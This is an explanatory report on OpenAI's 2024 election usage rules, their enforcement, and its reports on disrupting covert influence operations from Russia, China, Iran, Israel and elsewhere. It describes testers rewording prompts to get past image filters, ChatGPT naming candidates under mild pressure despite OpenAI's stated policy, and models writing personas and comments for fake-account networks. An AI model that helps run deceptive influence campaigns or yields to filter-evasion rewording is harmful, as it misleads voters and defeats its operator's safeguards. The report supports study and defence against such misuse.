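# OpenAI's 2024 election policies and its reports on covert influence operations

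## OpenAI's election rules of January 2024 and how they were enforced

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E. On 15 January 2024 it published rules for using its products around that year's elections. About two billion people could vote in 2024. The Mozilla Foundation (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on internet policy, counted about 50 countries holding elections, which together had roughly half the world's population. It was the first election year on that scale since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

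Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake images, recordings or videos of real people. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Most American adults expected AI tools to spread more false and misleading information during the elections, according to a poll cited in Quartz's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections*.

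The other worry was automated propaganda, especially in covert influence operations. A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Operators usually invent personas, fake identities that post on social media or sign articles, so that a message from a government or a hired firm looks like the view of ordinary citizens. Writing for dozens of personas in several languages used to take a staff, but a language model could plausibly do much of that work very cheaply. OpenAI also investigated and banned such operators, but its January rules mostly addressed people who build things openly with its models.

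OpenAI was reorganizing the relevant staff at the time. Five days before the announcement, Woo and Palazzolo (2024) reported in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* that the company appeared to have quietly given up a months-long search for a new head of trust and safety, the team meant to keep disinformation out of its products.

### The three prohibitions

In the announcement *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, OpenAI (2024) singled out three parts of its usage policies, the rules on what customers may do with its products. All three concerned "builders", people who make their own applications with OpenAI's models, either through the API (an interface that lets software send requests directly to the models) or as GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that users can share.

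The first rule barred applications for political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI said it was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion" and would keep the ban "until we know more". The usage policy went further than the announcement. As the Mozilla Foundation quoted it, the policy forbade "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying", including writing campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. That wording would cover ordinary ChatGPT users as well as developers.

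This was stricter than what the company had told the press a year earlier. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes a 2023 interview in which Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools for campaigning and added, "It's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here." OpenAI later returned to this distinction between any use and scaled use, and the current rule is based on it.

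Under the second rule, builders could not create chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, or institutions, such as a local government. OpenAI argued that people want to know whether they are dealing with a real person, business or government. The third rule prohibited applications that deter people from voting, including by giving false information about when, where or by whom votes can be cast, or by claiming that voting is pointless. OpenAI added a button to GPTs that let users report violations.

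### Image refusals, provenance and voting referrals

OpenAI could build some of this into its products. DALL·E declined requests for images of real people, including candidates. For the images it did produce, the company worked on provenance, meaning information that shows where an image came from and which tool made or changed it.

One method was the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a body of software companies, camera makers and online platforms. The generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of the image's origin to the file, so that anyone with the right software can check the record. The record is stored in the file's metadata and does not survive a screenshot. The other method was a classifier, a program that estimates from the picture itself whether DALL·E made it and so needs no attached record. OpenAI reported "promising early results"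 from internal tests, including on images altered in common ways, but gave no error rate in the announcement.

OpenAI also arranged for ChatGPT to direct people to CanIVote.org when they asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. It worked on this with the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most US states.

In May 2024 OpenAI extended several of these measures. ChatGPT began to direct European users to the European Parliament's official voting site ahead of the June election. OpenAI also gave researchers early access to the image classifier, joined C2PA's steering committee and endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill to ban the distribution of deceptive AI-generated audio, images or video of federal candidates in political advertising. Two years later Congress had not passed the bill, and OpenAI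 still endorsed it. In slides for the California Senate's elections committee, also from May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it had been restrained in its releases, noting that its video generator Sora was not yet public and that only researchers could use Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool, whose output carried a watermark. OpenAI also described a $2 million fund with Microsoft to train election authorities and civil society groups in AI literacy.

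### OpenAI's counts of November 2024

Three days after the US presidential election, OpenAI published figures on how the safeguards had performed. In the month before the election, ChatGPT directed people to CanIVote.org in about 1 million responses. On election day and the day after, it referred people who asked for results to news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters in about 2 million responses. The company also estimated that in the month before election day, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.

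OpenAI gave nothing to compare these numbers with. It did not say how many people asked a voting question and got no referral, or whether the text around the link was correct. It also did not give the total number of requests for pictures of the five politicians, or estimate how many succeeded. A filter could produce 250,000 refusals whether it stopped 99% of attempts or only half. It is also unclear how many of the requests were meant to deceive, since a good share were presumably made as jokes or out of curiosity. The figure does show that people made many attempts to create pictures of candidates with ChatGPT, and that the filter was in operation.

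The count also leaves out images that could cast doubt on an election without showing a candidate. A picture of ballots in the trash may do this better than a candidate's face. Outside testers had already found this gap in March.

### What outsiders found in 2024

On the day OpenAI announced the campaigning rule, Jesse McCrosky, an independent researcher working with the Mozilla Foundation, used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to produce campaign advertisements tailored to different kinds of American voters. It took perhaps five minutes and no special tricks. McCrosky inferred that OpenAI had not trained the model to refuse such requests or told it to in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Moderators might still have reviewed the exchange afterwards, but McCrosky had heard nothing from the company at the time of writing. One session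 cannot measure how often ChatGPT would comply, but it shows that the ban was at first a contractual term with no reliable technical barrier behind it.

OpenAI did enforce the term within a week, against a much more visible target. Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota, was challenging Biden in the New Hampshire primary. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had founded a super PAC (a political committee that may raise unlimited money but may not coordinate with the candidate) to support him, and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman had given it $1 million. The committee hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, a voice bot that used OpenAI's technology to talk with voters in real time in Phillips's persona. OpenAI removed the developer's account. A spokesperson said in a statement to Reuters, carried by Rappler, that the developer had been "knowingly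 violating" the rules against political campaigning and impersonating someone without consent.

Delphi disputed that it had knowingly broken the rules. According to NY1 (2024), it said it had mistakenly believed that the terms of service allowed the bot, which carried a disclaimer identifying it as an AI tool. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* reported that this was the first time OpenAI had acted against what it saw as misuse of its tools in a political campaign. The case shows that a disclaimer did not excuse a candidate bot. It is weaker evidence about enforcement in general, because Dean.Bot had its own web address and a well-funded sponsor, and the Washington Post was writing about it. Someone who copied ad text out of ChatGPT, as McCrosky did, was much less likely to be discovered.

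The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested four image generators more systematically (CCDH, 2024). It wrote 40 requests related to the US election, half about Trump or Biden in compromising situations and half about election fraud or voter intimidation. It tried each request in plain form first, then reworded it where necessary to get around the filters. A response counted as a failure if at least two of three researchers found an image realistic and capable of misleading people.

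| Image generator | All requests | Requests about voting |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 38% | 75% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 40% |
| ChatGPT Plus (DALL·E) | 28% | 55% |

*Share of test runs that produced a misleading image, from CCDH's report of March 2024.*

ChatGPT Plus had the lowest failure rate and blocked every image of a candidate. All 11 of its failures came from the 20 requests about voting, and only after the researchers reworded them. In the first round, it produced nothing they considered realistic. The refusal to depict real people therefore worked well, even against deliberate attempts to get round it. The filter was much less effective for scenes with no recognizable person in them, although OpenAI's content rules at the time named ballot boxes and protests as well as politicians. CCDH tested only what the tools would produce, so its ChatGPT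 results don't show how many such images people made or posted.

AI models from across the industry answered voters' questions poorly in early 2024. The AI Democracy Projects (2024), a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had election officials and other experts rate responses from five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A majority of the raters judged about half of the responses inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. In one case, four of the five models said that voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before election day, although the state has allowed same-day registration since 2019. The testers used APIs, as PBS noted, so they did not test the CanIVote.org referral that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT.

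### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had justified the campaigning ban by saying it did not yet know enough about persuasion. It also addressed persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for before releasing a model. The first version included persuasion, but OpenAI removed it from the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April.

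The new text restricts the framework to risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI wrote that risks from persuasion "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. It would continue to study how persuasive its models are. The accompanying post, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company will instead handle these risks through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), its restriction on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI had introduced the restriction as a stopgap pending research on persuasion, but it was now part of the company's standing policy on those risks.

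Opinion on the change was divided. One expert told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" (large language models). An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI told the magazine it was reasonable to handle the matter through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to measure before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI did not keep persuasion even as a research category, the framework's term for capabilities that the company studies without yet setting thresholds. The objection has some force, because OpenAI created the research categories for capabilities that lack a good test, and persuasion may be one of them.

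OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations under European Union and California law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes tiers of capability, with examples, for the other three risks, which are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It gives none for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

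### The campaigning rule today

OpenAI's formal ban is as broad as before. The 29 October version of its *Usage policies* (2025) forbids any use for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". But an OpenAI help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines political campaigning much more narrowly, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Bernard (2026) pointed out this contrast in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. In substance, the company has returned to the position that Malfacini described in 2023.

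Campaigns may now use ChatGPT for internal memos, research summaries, data analysis, accessibility and compliance work. They may also have it draft a speech or suggest slogans if a person delivers them. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls, posts or comments at scale, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. Messages tailored to individuals or groups are prohibited even if a human reviews each one. The restrictions apply to all users, not only official campaigns.

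Dean.Bot would still violate this standard, and McCrosky's tailored advertisements probably would too. Help with a candidate's speech would not, though the January 2024 wording appeared to prohibit it. In explaining the limits, OpenAI no longer mentions a lack of knowledge about persuasion. It now says they give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI".

### Safeguards and tests in the 2026 midterms

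In 2024, ChatGPT mostly referred people to other sources for election information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a system for the US midterm elections of November 2026 in which ChatGPT supplies much of that information itself. It uses data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles registration deadlines and polling places with election officials, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. It also links to official sources alongside the voting information. OpenAI refuses political advertising, an issue that became relevant once it began selling ads in its products.

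When someone asks for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, OpenAI's system now returns a cartoon-like illustration so that nobody mistakes it for a photograph. ChatGPT failed on such requests in more than half of CCDH's 2024 test runs. OpenAI's 2026 plan does not repeat the general refusal to depict candidates. In addition to the C2PA record, the company now uses SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which can survive a screenshot, and offers a public tool that checks images for either signal. Bernard notes that, according to the tool's FAQ, a determined person can still remove both.

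The accuracy of chatbots' later answers about voting varied a good deal with who was asking and what they asked. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presented a study of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that people commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in about one answer in ten, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and Anthropic's Claude in one in three. NPR reported these figures the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

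*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, found fault with 29% of the responses to its general questions in English, but more than half of those were incomplete or unclear rather than inaccurate or outdated. CyberScoop reported that researchers and experts consider AI systems better at basic facts than before but still far too unreliable to be a voter's main source. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county. Errors were frequent, and ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race for one Missouri address. They concluded that the partnerships for election data had not prevented significant errors. The chatbots did worse on this task perhaps because a complete ballot requires the right district and a current list of candidates for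 every office, whereas a deadline is a single fact that Democracy Works can supply.

NPR also tested a promise from 2024. After that year's election, OpenAI said it had worked to ensure ChatGPT would not recommend candidates "even when asked explicitly". McQue's report describes how five chatbots, including ChatGPT, at first declined to tell three invented New York voters whom to choose. After two or three more messages, ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters, but not to the independent. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. He may well be right. With three personas in one state, NPR could show that ChatGPT can name candidates under mild pressure, but not how often it does so for real voters.

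## The May 2024 report on five covert operations

On 30 May 2024, OpenAI published its first account of customers using its models for covert influence operations. Its January rules had mostly concerned people who used the models openly. According to *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and the longer report published with it, OpenAI had disrupted five operations in three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. It found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased any operation's audience.

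Ben Nimmo, who had earlier tracked influence operations at Meta and had joined OpenAI that February, wrote the report. In June he briefed national security officials in Washington. According to a profile in the Sun Journal, officials had printed the report and tabbed its key findings.

### How the investigators worked

A social media platform can see an influence operation's fake accounts, their posts and the reactions, but usually can't tell whether AI wrote the text. OpenAI can see what a customer asked for and what the model returned, but it acknowledged that it does not always know where the output goes. Outside researchers see less than either. Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, explains in *The AI propaganda bots are here* that her team had seen what looked like AI-generated accounts replying to people on X, but could not say that a particular state had generated a particular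 post.

Nimmo's investigators compared what the models had written for a suspicious group of customers with public posts on Telegram, X and other sites. An account that repeatedly posted the models' texts probably belonged to the operation, and the likes and replies under its posts gave some idea of how real people had received them. OpenAI then banned the customers' accounts and sent threat indicators, such as domains and account names, to other companies. It also published some of the domains so that outside researchers could continue the search.

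OpenAI used its own AI tools to sort through the material, which it said cut the investigations from weeks or months to days. It also relied heavily on work by platforms and independent researchers, who had already written about four of the five operations. Each case study describes the actor (who was behind the operation), the behavior (how it worked) and the content (what it published), and ends with a rating on the Breakout Scale.

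### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the scale before joining OpenAI, in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to the paper's summary, the scale sorts operations into six categories by how many platforms carry their content and how many communities it reaches. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Nimmo describes a community as a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. He counts traditional media and celebrities' statements as platforms, along with social networks.

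| Category | How far the content spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repeat a message nobody else retweets |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
| 3 | Several communities on several social media platforms | Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, when influencers in several countries picked up its content in late 2020 |
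| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then the UK opposition leader, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run |

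*Definitions from Nimmo's 2020 paper, examples from the 2022 essay.*

An operation moves up the scale when its content reaches people who were not looking for it, regardless of the size of its audience. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category 1 if its posts never spread beyond those followers, who already agree with it.

### Two Russian operations

OpenAI discovered Bad Grammar itself and named it for its poor English. The operators used the models to debug code that apparently automated posting on the messaging app Telegram, then to write short replies to specific Telegram posts. At least a dozen accounts published the replies. The operators asked for the English replies to be written as invented Americans on the left and right, who sometimes disagreed with each other under the same post. Many of these replies argued that the United States should stop supporting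 Ukraine. Replies in Russian accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West. After the terrorist attack in Moscow in March 2024, for which Russia detained four Tajik nationals, a new set of accounts called for unity between Tajiks and Russians.

Very few of the comments received a like or a reply, and they were usually a minority of the replies under any post, so they did not drown out other views. One of the three channels where the operators most liked to comment claimed to belong to a conservative American veteran, but Meta had traced it to Iran. The operators also used the models to write what looked like private messages, apparently to someone running a cryptocurrency scam.

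Doppelganger was much better known. It had spent years imitating Western news sites to weaken support for Ukraine, and the US Treasury had linked it to the Kremlin. OpenAI banned four clusters of accounts, each with its own job, which suggested an organization with specialized teams. One cluster wrote comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG. Another translated Russian articles into English and French for a Doppelganger website, and a third wrote and corrected articles for a French one. The last turned articles from a German site into posts for a Facebook page and group.

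The comments did badly. On 9GAG, typical posts drew 5 to 10 upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes. A few of those accounts added "lol" or "hahaha", and other users often called them bots. On X, typical posts had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. OpenAI concluded that the shares were probably fake, because a thousand real people would be unlikely to share a post without any of them liking it.

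### Spamouflage and IUVM

Spamouflage praises the Chinese government and attacks its critics. The FBI has attributed some of its activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security. Spamouflage's operators asked OpenAI's models to summarize critics' social media posts, debug code and write text in several languages, including articles that accused Japan of polluting the Pacific with water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. In April 2024 they staged a conversation on X about the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, using the models to write all of it. One account criticized Cai, and others posted ten comments in reply. OpenAI saw no real account join in, and the only recorded views of some other Spamouflage posts came from OpenAI's own investigators.

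The models also helped design a website that published personal information about Chinese critics living abroad and called them traitors, but the models did not write its text. The site is hard to judge by the size of its audience, because its purpose may have been to frighten the people it named, and it could do that if only they or their relatives saw it.

The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian organization that researchers had followed since 2018, used the models to write and proofread articles in English and French that praised Iran and criticized Israel and the United States. It also used them to generate headlines and website tags. On one article, the first two tags included part of the model's reply to the request, which suggests that software had copied the output to the website or that nobody had read it. The FBI had seized IUVM's earlier domains in 2020, and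 social networks had repeatedly removed its accounts. OpenAI found three remaining accounts, on TikTok and the Russian networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki, with 10, 76 and 274 followers.

### STOIC, the operation for hire

The fifth operation belonged to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. OpenAI nicknamed the operation Zero Zeno, with "Zero" referring to the engagement it attracted and "Zeno" to the founder of Stoic philosophy. STOIC used OpenAI's models to invent personas with specified ages, genders and locations, and to write articles and comments for them. The output appeared on X, Facebook, Instagram and four websites that posed as activist groups. Most of it concerned the war in Gaza or relations between Jews and Muslims. Some posts accused pro-Palestinian students in the United States of promoting terrorism, some warned Canadians about "radical Islamists", and some presented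 Qatar's investments as a threat to American life. Posts in Hebrew praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation.

STOIC moved its fake accounts from one campaign to another, so an account that had posted about Canada might post about India a few days later. In early May, during India's general election, the network began to criticize the ruling BJP and praise the opposition Congress party. This was the clearest attempt in the report to influence an election then under way. OpenAI stopped some of this activity less than 24 hours after it began, which left it almost no time to find an audience.

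OpenAI saw little engagement except from the network's own accounts, but warned that its figures might be incomplete because Meta and X had already disabled many of them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) fills part of that gap. The company had removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group. About 500 accounts followed the pages, fewer than 100 had joined the group and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. De Vynck, in *OpenAI finds Russians, Chinese used its tech for propaganda campaigns*, reported about 2,600 "legitimate followers", which is roughly the sum of those three figures. The real audience was probably smaller, because Meta found that the network appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Real users often replied that the network's comments were propaganda.

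OpenAI had identified the firm but not its client. In June the New York Times reported, in a story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and set aside about $2 million for it. The accounts focused on members of Congress, especially Black Democrats, and urged them to keep funding Israel's military. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the reports, according to OPB's *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (2024). The campaign was still active on X at the time. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) had first exposed part of the network. In December, its *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) identified more than fifty further accounts that appeared to have some connection to it.

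### Why Bad Grammar was a 1 and the others a 2

OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category 1 because it found the operation's comments only on Telegram and saw no significant sign that people outside the network spread them. It put the other four operations in Category 2 because they published on several platforms, though it saw no significant sign that outsiders spread their content either.

The higher rating therefore does not mean a larger audience. IUVM ranked above Bad Grammar although its three social media accounts had 360 followers between them.

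Bad Grammar could also arguably be rated a 2. Category 2 includes content that reaches several communities on a single platform, and the operation commented in two languages under channels with quite different readers. Nimmo's 2022 essay puts a Russian campaign in Category 2 because its memes reached Black Lives Matter supporters, gun-rights supporters and other groups, all on Instagram. OpenAI may have reasoned that a comment hasn't reached a channel's community if almost nobody responds. The report's main finding would hold under either rating, but choosing between the lower categories requires some judgment.

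### More output, about the same audience

No operation relied on AI alone. Spamouflage accounts posted fluent English generated by the models, but both before and afterwards they also posted clumsy English apparently written by people. Doppelganger put new comments beside memes that were years old. The models mainly helped operators produce more content, make fewer language errors and do routine work such as translation. Several operations also used the models to reply to their own posts, which made threads look busy but attracted no authentic engagement.

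The operators remained careless. Bad Grammar posted messages in which the model refused a request, and Doppelganger put a comment about Ukraine on a video about Gaza. Several STOIC accounts shared one profile picture, and sometimes two of them answered the same post. The groups could produce more text, but they had no credible way to get it to people. Nimmo told NPR that new technology had not solved their "old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (*In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China*, Michigan Public, 2024).

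The evidence for this is good for these five operations. The reactions were public, and Meta, which had its own data, reached a similar conclusion about STOIC. It is harder to show that AI made no difference to their reach, because that requires comparing each operation with itself before it used AI. Researchers had followed Spamouflage since 2019 and had rarely seen it reach real people, which provides a rough baseline. There is no baseline for Bad Grammar, because nobody had reported on it before.

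Audience figures also don't measure any savings in labor. If a model lets two people do the work of ten, the operation benefits even if nobody reads its posts, and it can use the savings for distribution. OpenAI described such productivity gains but did not estimate their size.

### Operations outside OpenAI's view

The report could include only operations that OpenAI had caught. Nimmo acknowledged to reporters that other groups might be using the tools without the company's knowledge. "What you have is what we've got so far," he said in Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns*. The five operations do not include a Russian fake-news operation, run by an American, that Axios said had reportedly used OpenAI's tools. Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into a report limited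 to operations that had been detected.

Operations missing from the report may well be more effective than the ones in it. Investigators are more likely to catch people who publish a model's refusals, or who belong to a network that others have studied for years. DiResta thought that STOIC, despite its budget, did not seem particularly good at any part of its job, so its failure is weak evidence of what a competent firm could do with the same models. But successful operations may also be easier to catch, since a large audience would attract more attention from investigators.

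Operators could also use other companies' models, or open models on their own computers, and OpenAI would not see that activity. OpenAI's later report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators apparently made by other companies.

OpenAI rated the harm done with its own products, using a scale devised by the employee who applied it. The company benefits from low ratings. The criteria are public, and outsiders can check some of the posts and domains, but they cannot inspect the prompts or find out which cases OpenAI left out. Meta's findings on STOIC provide some outside evidence, although Meta was also assessing abuse of its own services.

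### Measuring spread instead of persuasion

Nimmo deliberately designed the Breakout Scale to measure how far content spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. Researchers who uncover an operation seldom know what its operators hoped to achieve, and a study of its effect on opinion would need far more data and could begin only afterwards. In the 2020 paper he therefore calls for evidence that is "observable, replicable, verifiable" and available from the moment of posting. In the 2022 essay he speaks of "potential impact" and makes the more modest claim that content must be seen to persuade anyone, though it may still fail to persuade those who see it.

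The scale also helps investigators decide what to do next. They can quietly watch a Category 1 or 2 operation until they know who runs it. For a Category 3, Nimmo suggests that they tell the platforms but hold off on telling the public, since press coverage could push the operation into Category 4. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six ways of assessing disinformation and found that only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own index offered clear scoring and thresholds. It noted that the Breakout Scale gives more weight to reach than to harm, and its table lists no indicator of changed beliefs for the scale.

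This tradeoff is reasonable for operations that want a mass audience, as most of the five apparently did, but less so for others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the scale is of limited use when an operation does not need wide exposure. It proposes a framework that also considers conversations between individuals and AI, how fake accounts settle into a community, and information within the models.

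The paper starts from a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). A commercial operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries and used Anthropic's model Claude to decide when each account should like, share, comment or stay silent. Nothing went viral, but the operator was not aiming for that. The accounts were supposed to promote moderate political views over a long period, and they engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. Anthropic's figure does not show how many of those people responded or whether any were persuaded. But a measure based on whether content breaks out would probably give such an operation a low score even if it worked.

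Parts of the May report raise the same difficulty. STOIC's campaign targeted members of Congress, and convincing a few legislators would have mattered more than a million views. The scale would capture a legislator repeating the message or acting on it publicly, but not a private change of mind. According to De Vynck, Nimmo's team also found no long, personal conversations meant to win someone over and no messages tailored to individuals using their data. The weak results of mass commenting are therefore poor evidence of how well those methods would work.

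A rating can also go out of date quickly. Nimmo compares a long operation to a windstorm with gusts and lulls, and recommends rating its moments separately. Spamouflage usually stayed in Category 2, but it reached Category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its pandemic videos to 1.7 million followers. Secondary Infektion made the same jump when Corbyn publicized its material. When the May report came out, Nimmo warned that operations that had failed for years could "suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them", and OpenAI later rated some operations above Category 2.

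## The August and October 2024 reports and the cases that followed

OpenAI next reported an Iranian operation that wrote about both candidates for US president. Microsoft had described some of the operation's websites in early August 2024 under the name Storm-2035, and OpenAI used that information to find and ban a group of ChatGPT accounts. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), published on 16 August, describes how the operators generated long articles for five websites, some of which posed as progressive news outlets and others as conservative ones. The operators also generated short comments in English and Spanish for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. One X account attacked Kamala Harris under the hashtag #DumpKamala, while another attacked Donald Trump under #DumpTrump. For some comments, the operators asked ChatGPT to rewrite posts by other social media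 users.

Their main topics were the election, the war in Gaza and Israel's presence at the Olympic Games. Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that people had shared the articles on social media. It rated the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale.

OpenAI's investigation of the ChatGPT accounts also added to Microsoft's findings by showing that the people behind the websites were running the X and Instagram accounts too. Meta then linked the Instagram account, which posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, to an older Iranian campaign. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes how one operator, apparently trying to turn the exposure into a success, asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's findings proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI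 never found the article online.

### The October 2024 findings

That longer report came out on 9 October 2024, four weeks before the US election. OpenAI said in the accompanying post, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. The total includes influence operations, but also a gambling spam network, a hoax and several groups of hackers, among them a suspected Chinese group that had sent malware to OpenAI employees.

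Four networks had produced at least some content about elections: the Israeli firm STOIC, Storm-2035, A2Z and a Rwandan network. STOIC's comments on India were short-lived, and only the Rwandan network dealt exclusively with elections. OpenAI put all four in Category 2 and wrote that it had seen no election-related operation go viral or build a lasting audience "through their use of our models". That wording does not rule out an operation that uses the models but finds its audience by other means, as two did in 2026.

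OpenAI also reported that it most often saw operators use its models in an intermediate phase, after they had acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they published anything. This is when they write a persona's biography and posts. Email and internet providers may notice the earlier phase and social networks the later one, so an AI company can supply information that the others lack. OpenAI gave Storm-2035 as an example.

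The finding partly reflects what OpenAI sells, because people use a chatbot to produce text, code and images, and the company would seldom see them buying accounts or followers. But it also fits most of these operations, which had plenty of content to post but reached very few readers.

### A2Z: fewer staff and a single point of failure

The A2Z operation used OpenAI's models for much of the intermediate phase. OpenAI traced it to the United States and named it for its frequent praise of Azerbaijan. Through the API, the operators had the models write biographies for fake personas, analyze other people's posts, draft replies in at least 11 languages and proofread them. The replies then appeared on X and Facebook.

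The personas promoted a range of causes. Some promoted Azerbaijan as an energy supplier to Europe, occasionally in reply to criticism of its human rights record, and others recommended the United Arab Emirates to investors. One persona posed as an American liberal who opposed Trump. French personas on Facebook attacked President Emmanuel Macron and supported the far-right National Rally. OpenAI thought this range might be a sign that a commercial firm ran the operation.

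OpenAI identified about 150 accounts in the A2Z operation and suspected there were hundreds. It judged that, before AI, an operation of this size would probably have needed a large team of trolls, which would have raised costs and the risk of a leak. Using AI did not bring A2Z a large audience. The most popular account that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and most had around 15 to 25. The most popular Facebook post drew 36 reactions. Real people sometimes replied, if only to disagree, and OpenAI placed A2Z at the top of Category 2, with a risk that it would reach Category 3.

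The operators had used the models for nearly every step between opening an account and posting from it, so one ban interrupted them all. OpenAI cut them off in early June, shortly before the European Parliament elections, and the accounts it had identified stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, France and the UK. This is some of the best evidence in the series that AI mattered to an operation's output, because it compares the same accounts with and without the models. OpenAI had also passed information to other companies, and social networks may have suspended some of the accounts, but that would not easily explain the silence of those that resumed posting in late August.

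A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but they had not come from OpenAI's models. A year later, OpenAI linked the actor behind A2Z to the commercial operation that Anthropic had caught using Claude to direct its fake accounts. A2Z was easy to interrupt because it depended on one AI company, but the people behind it could switch to another.

### Rwandan hashtags and smaller networks

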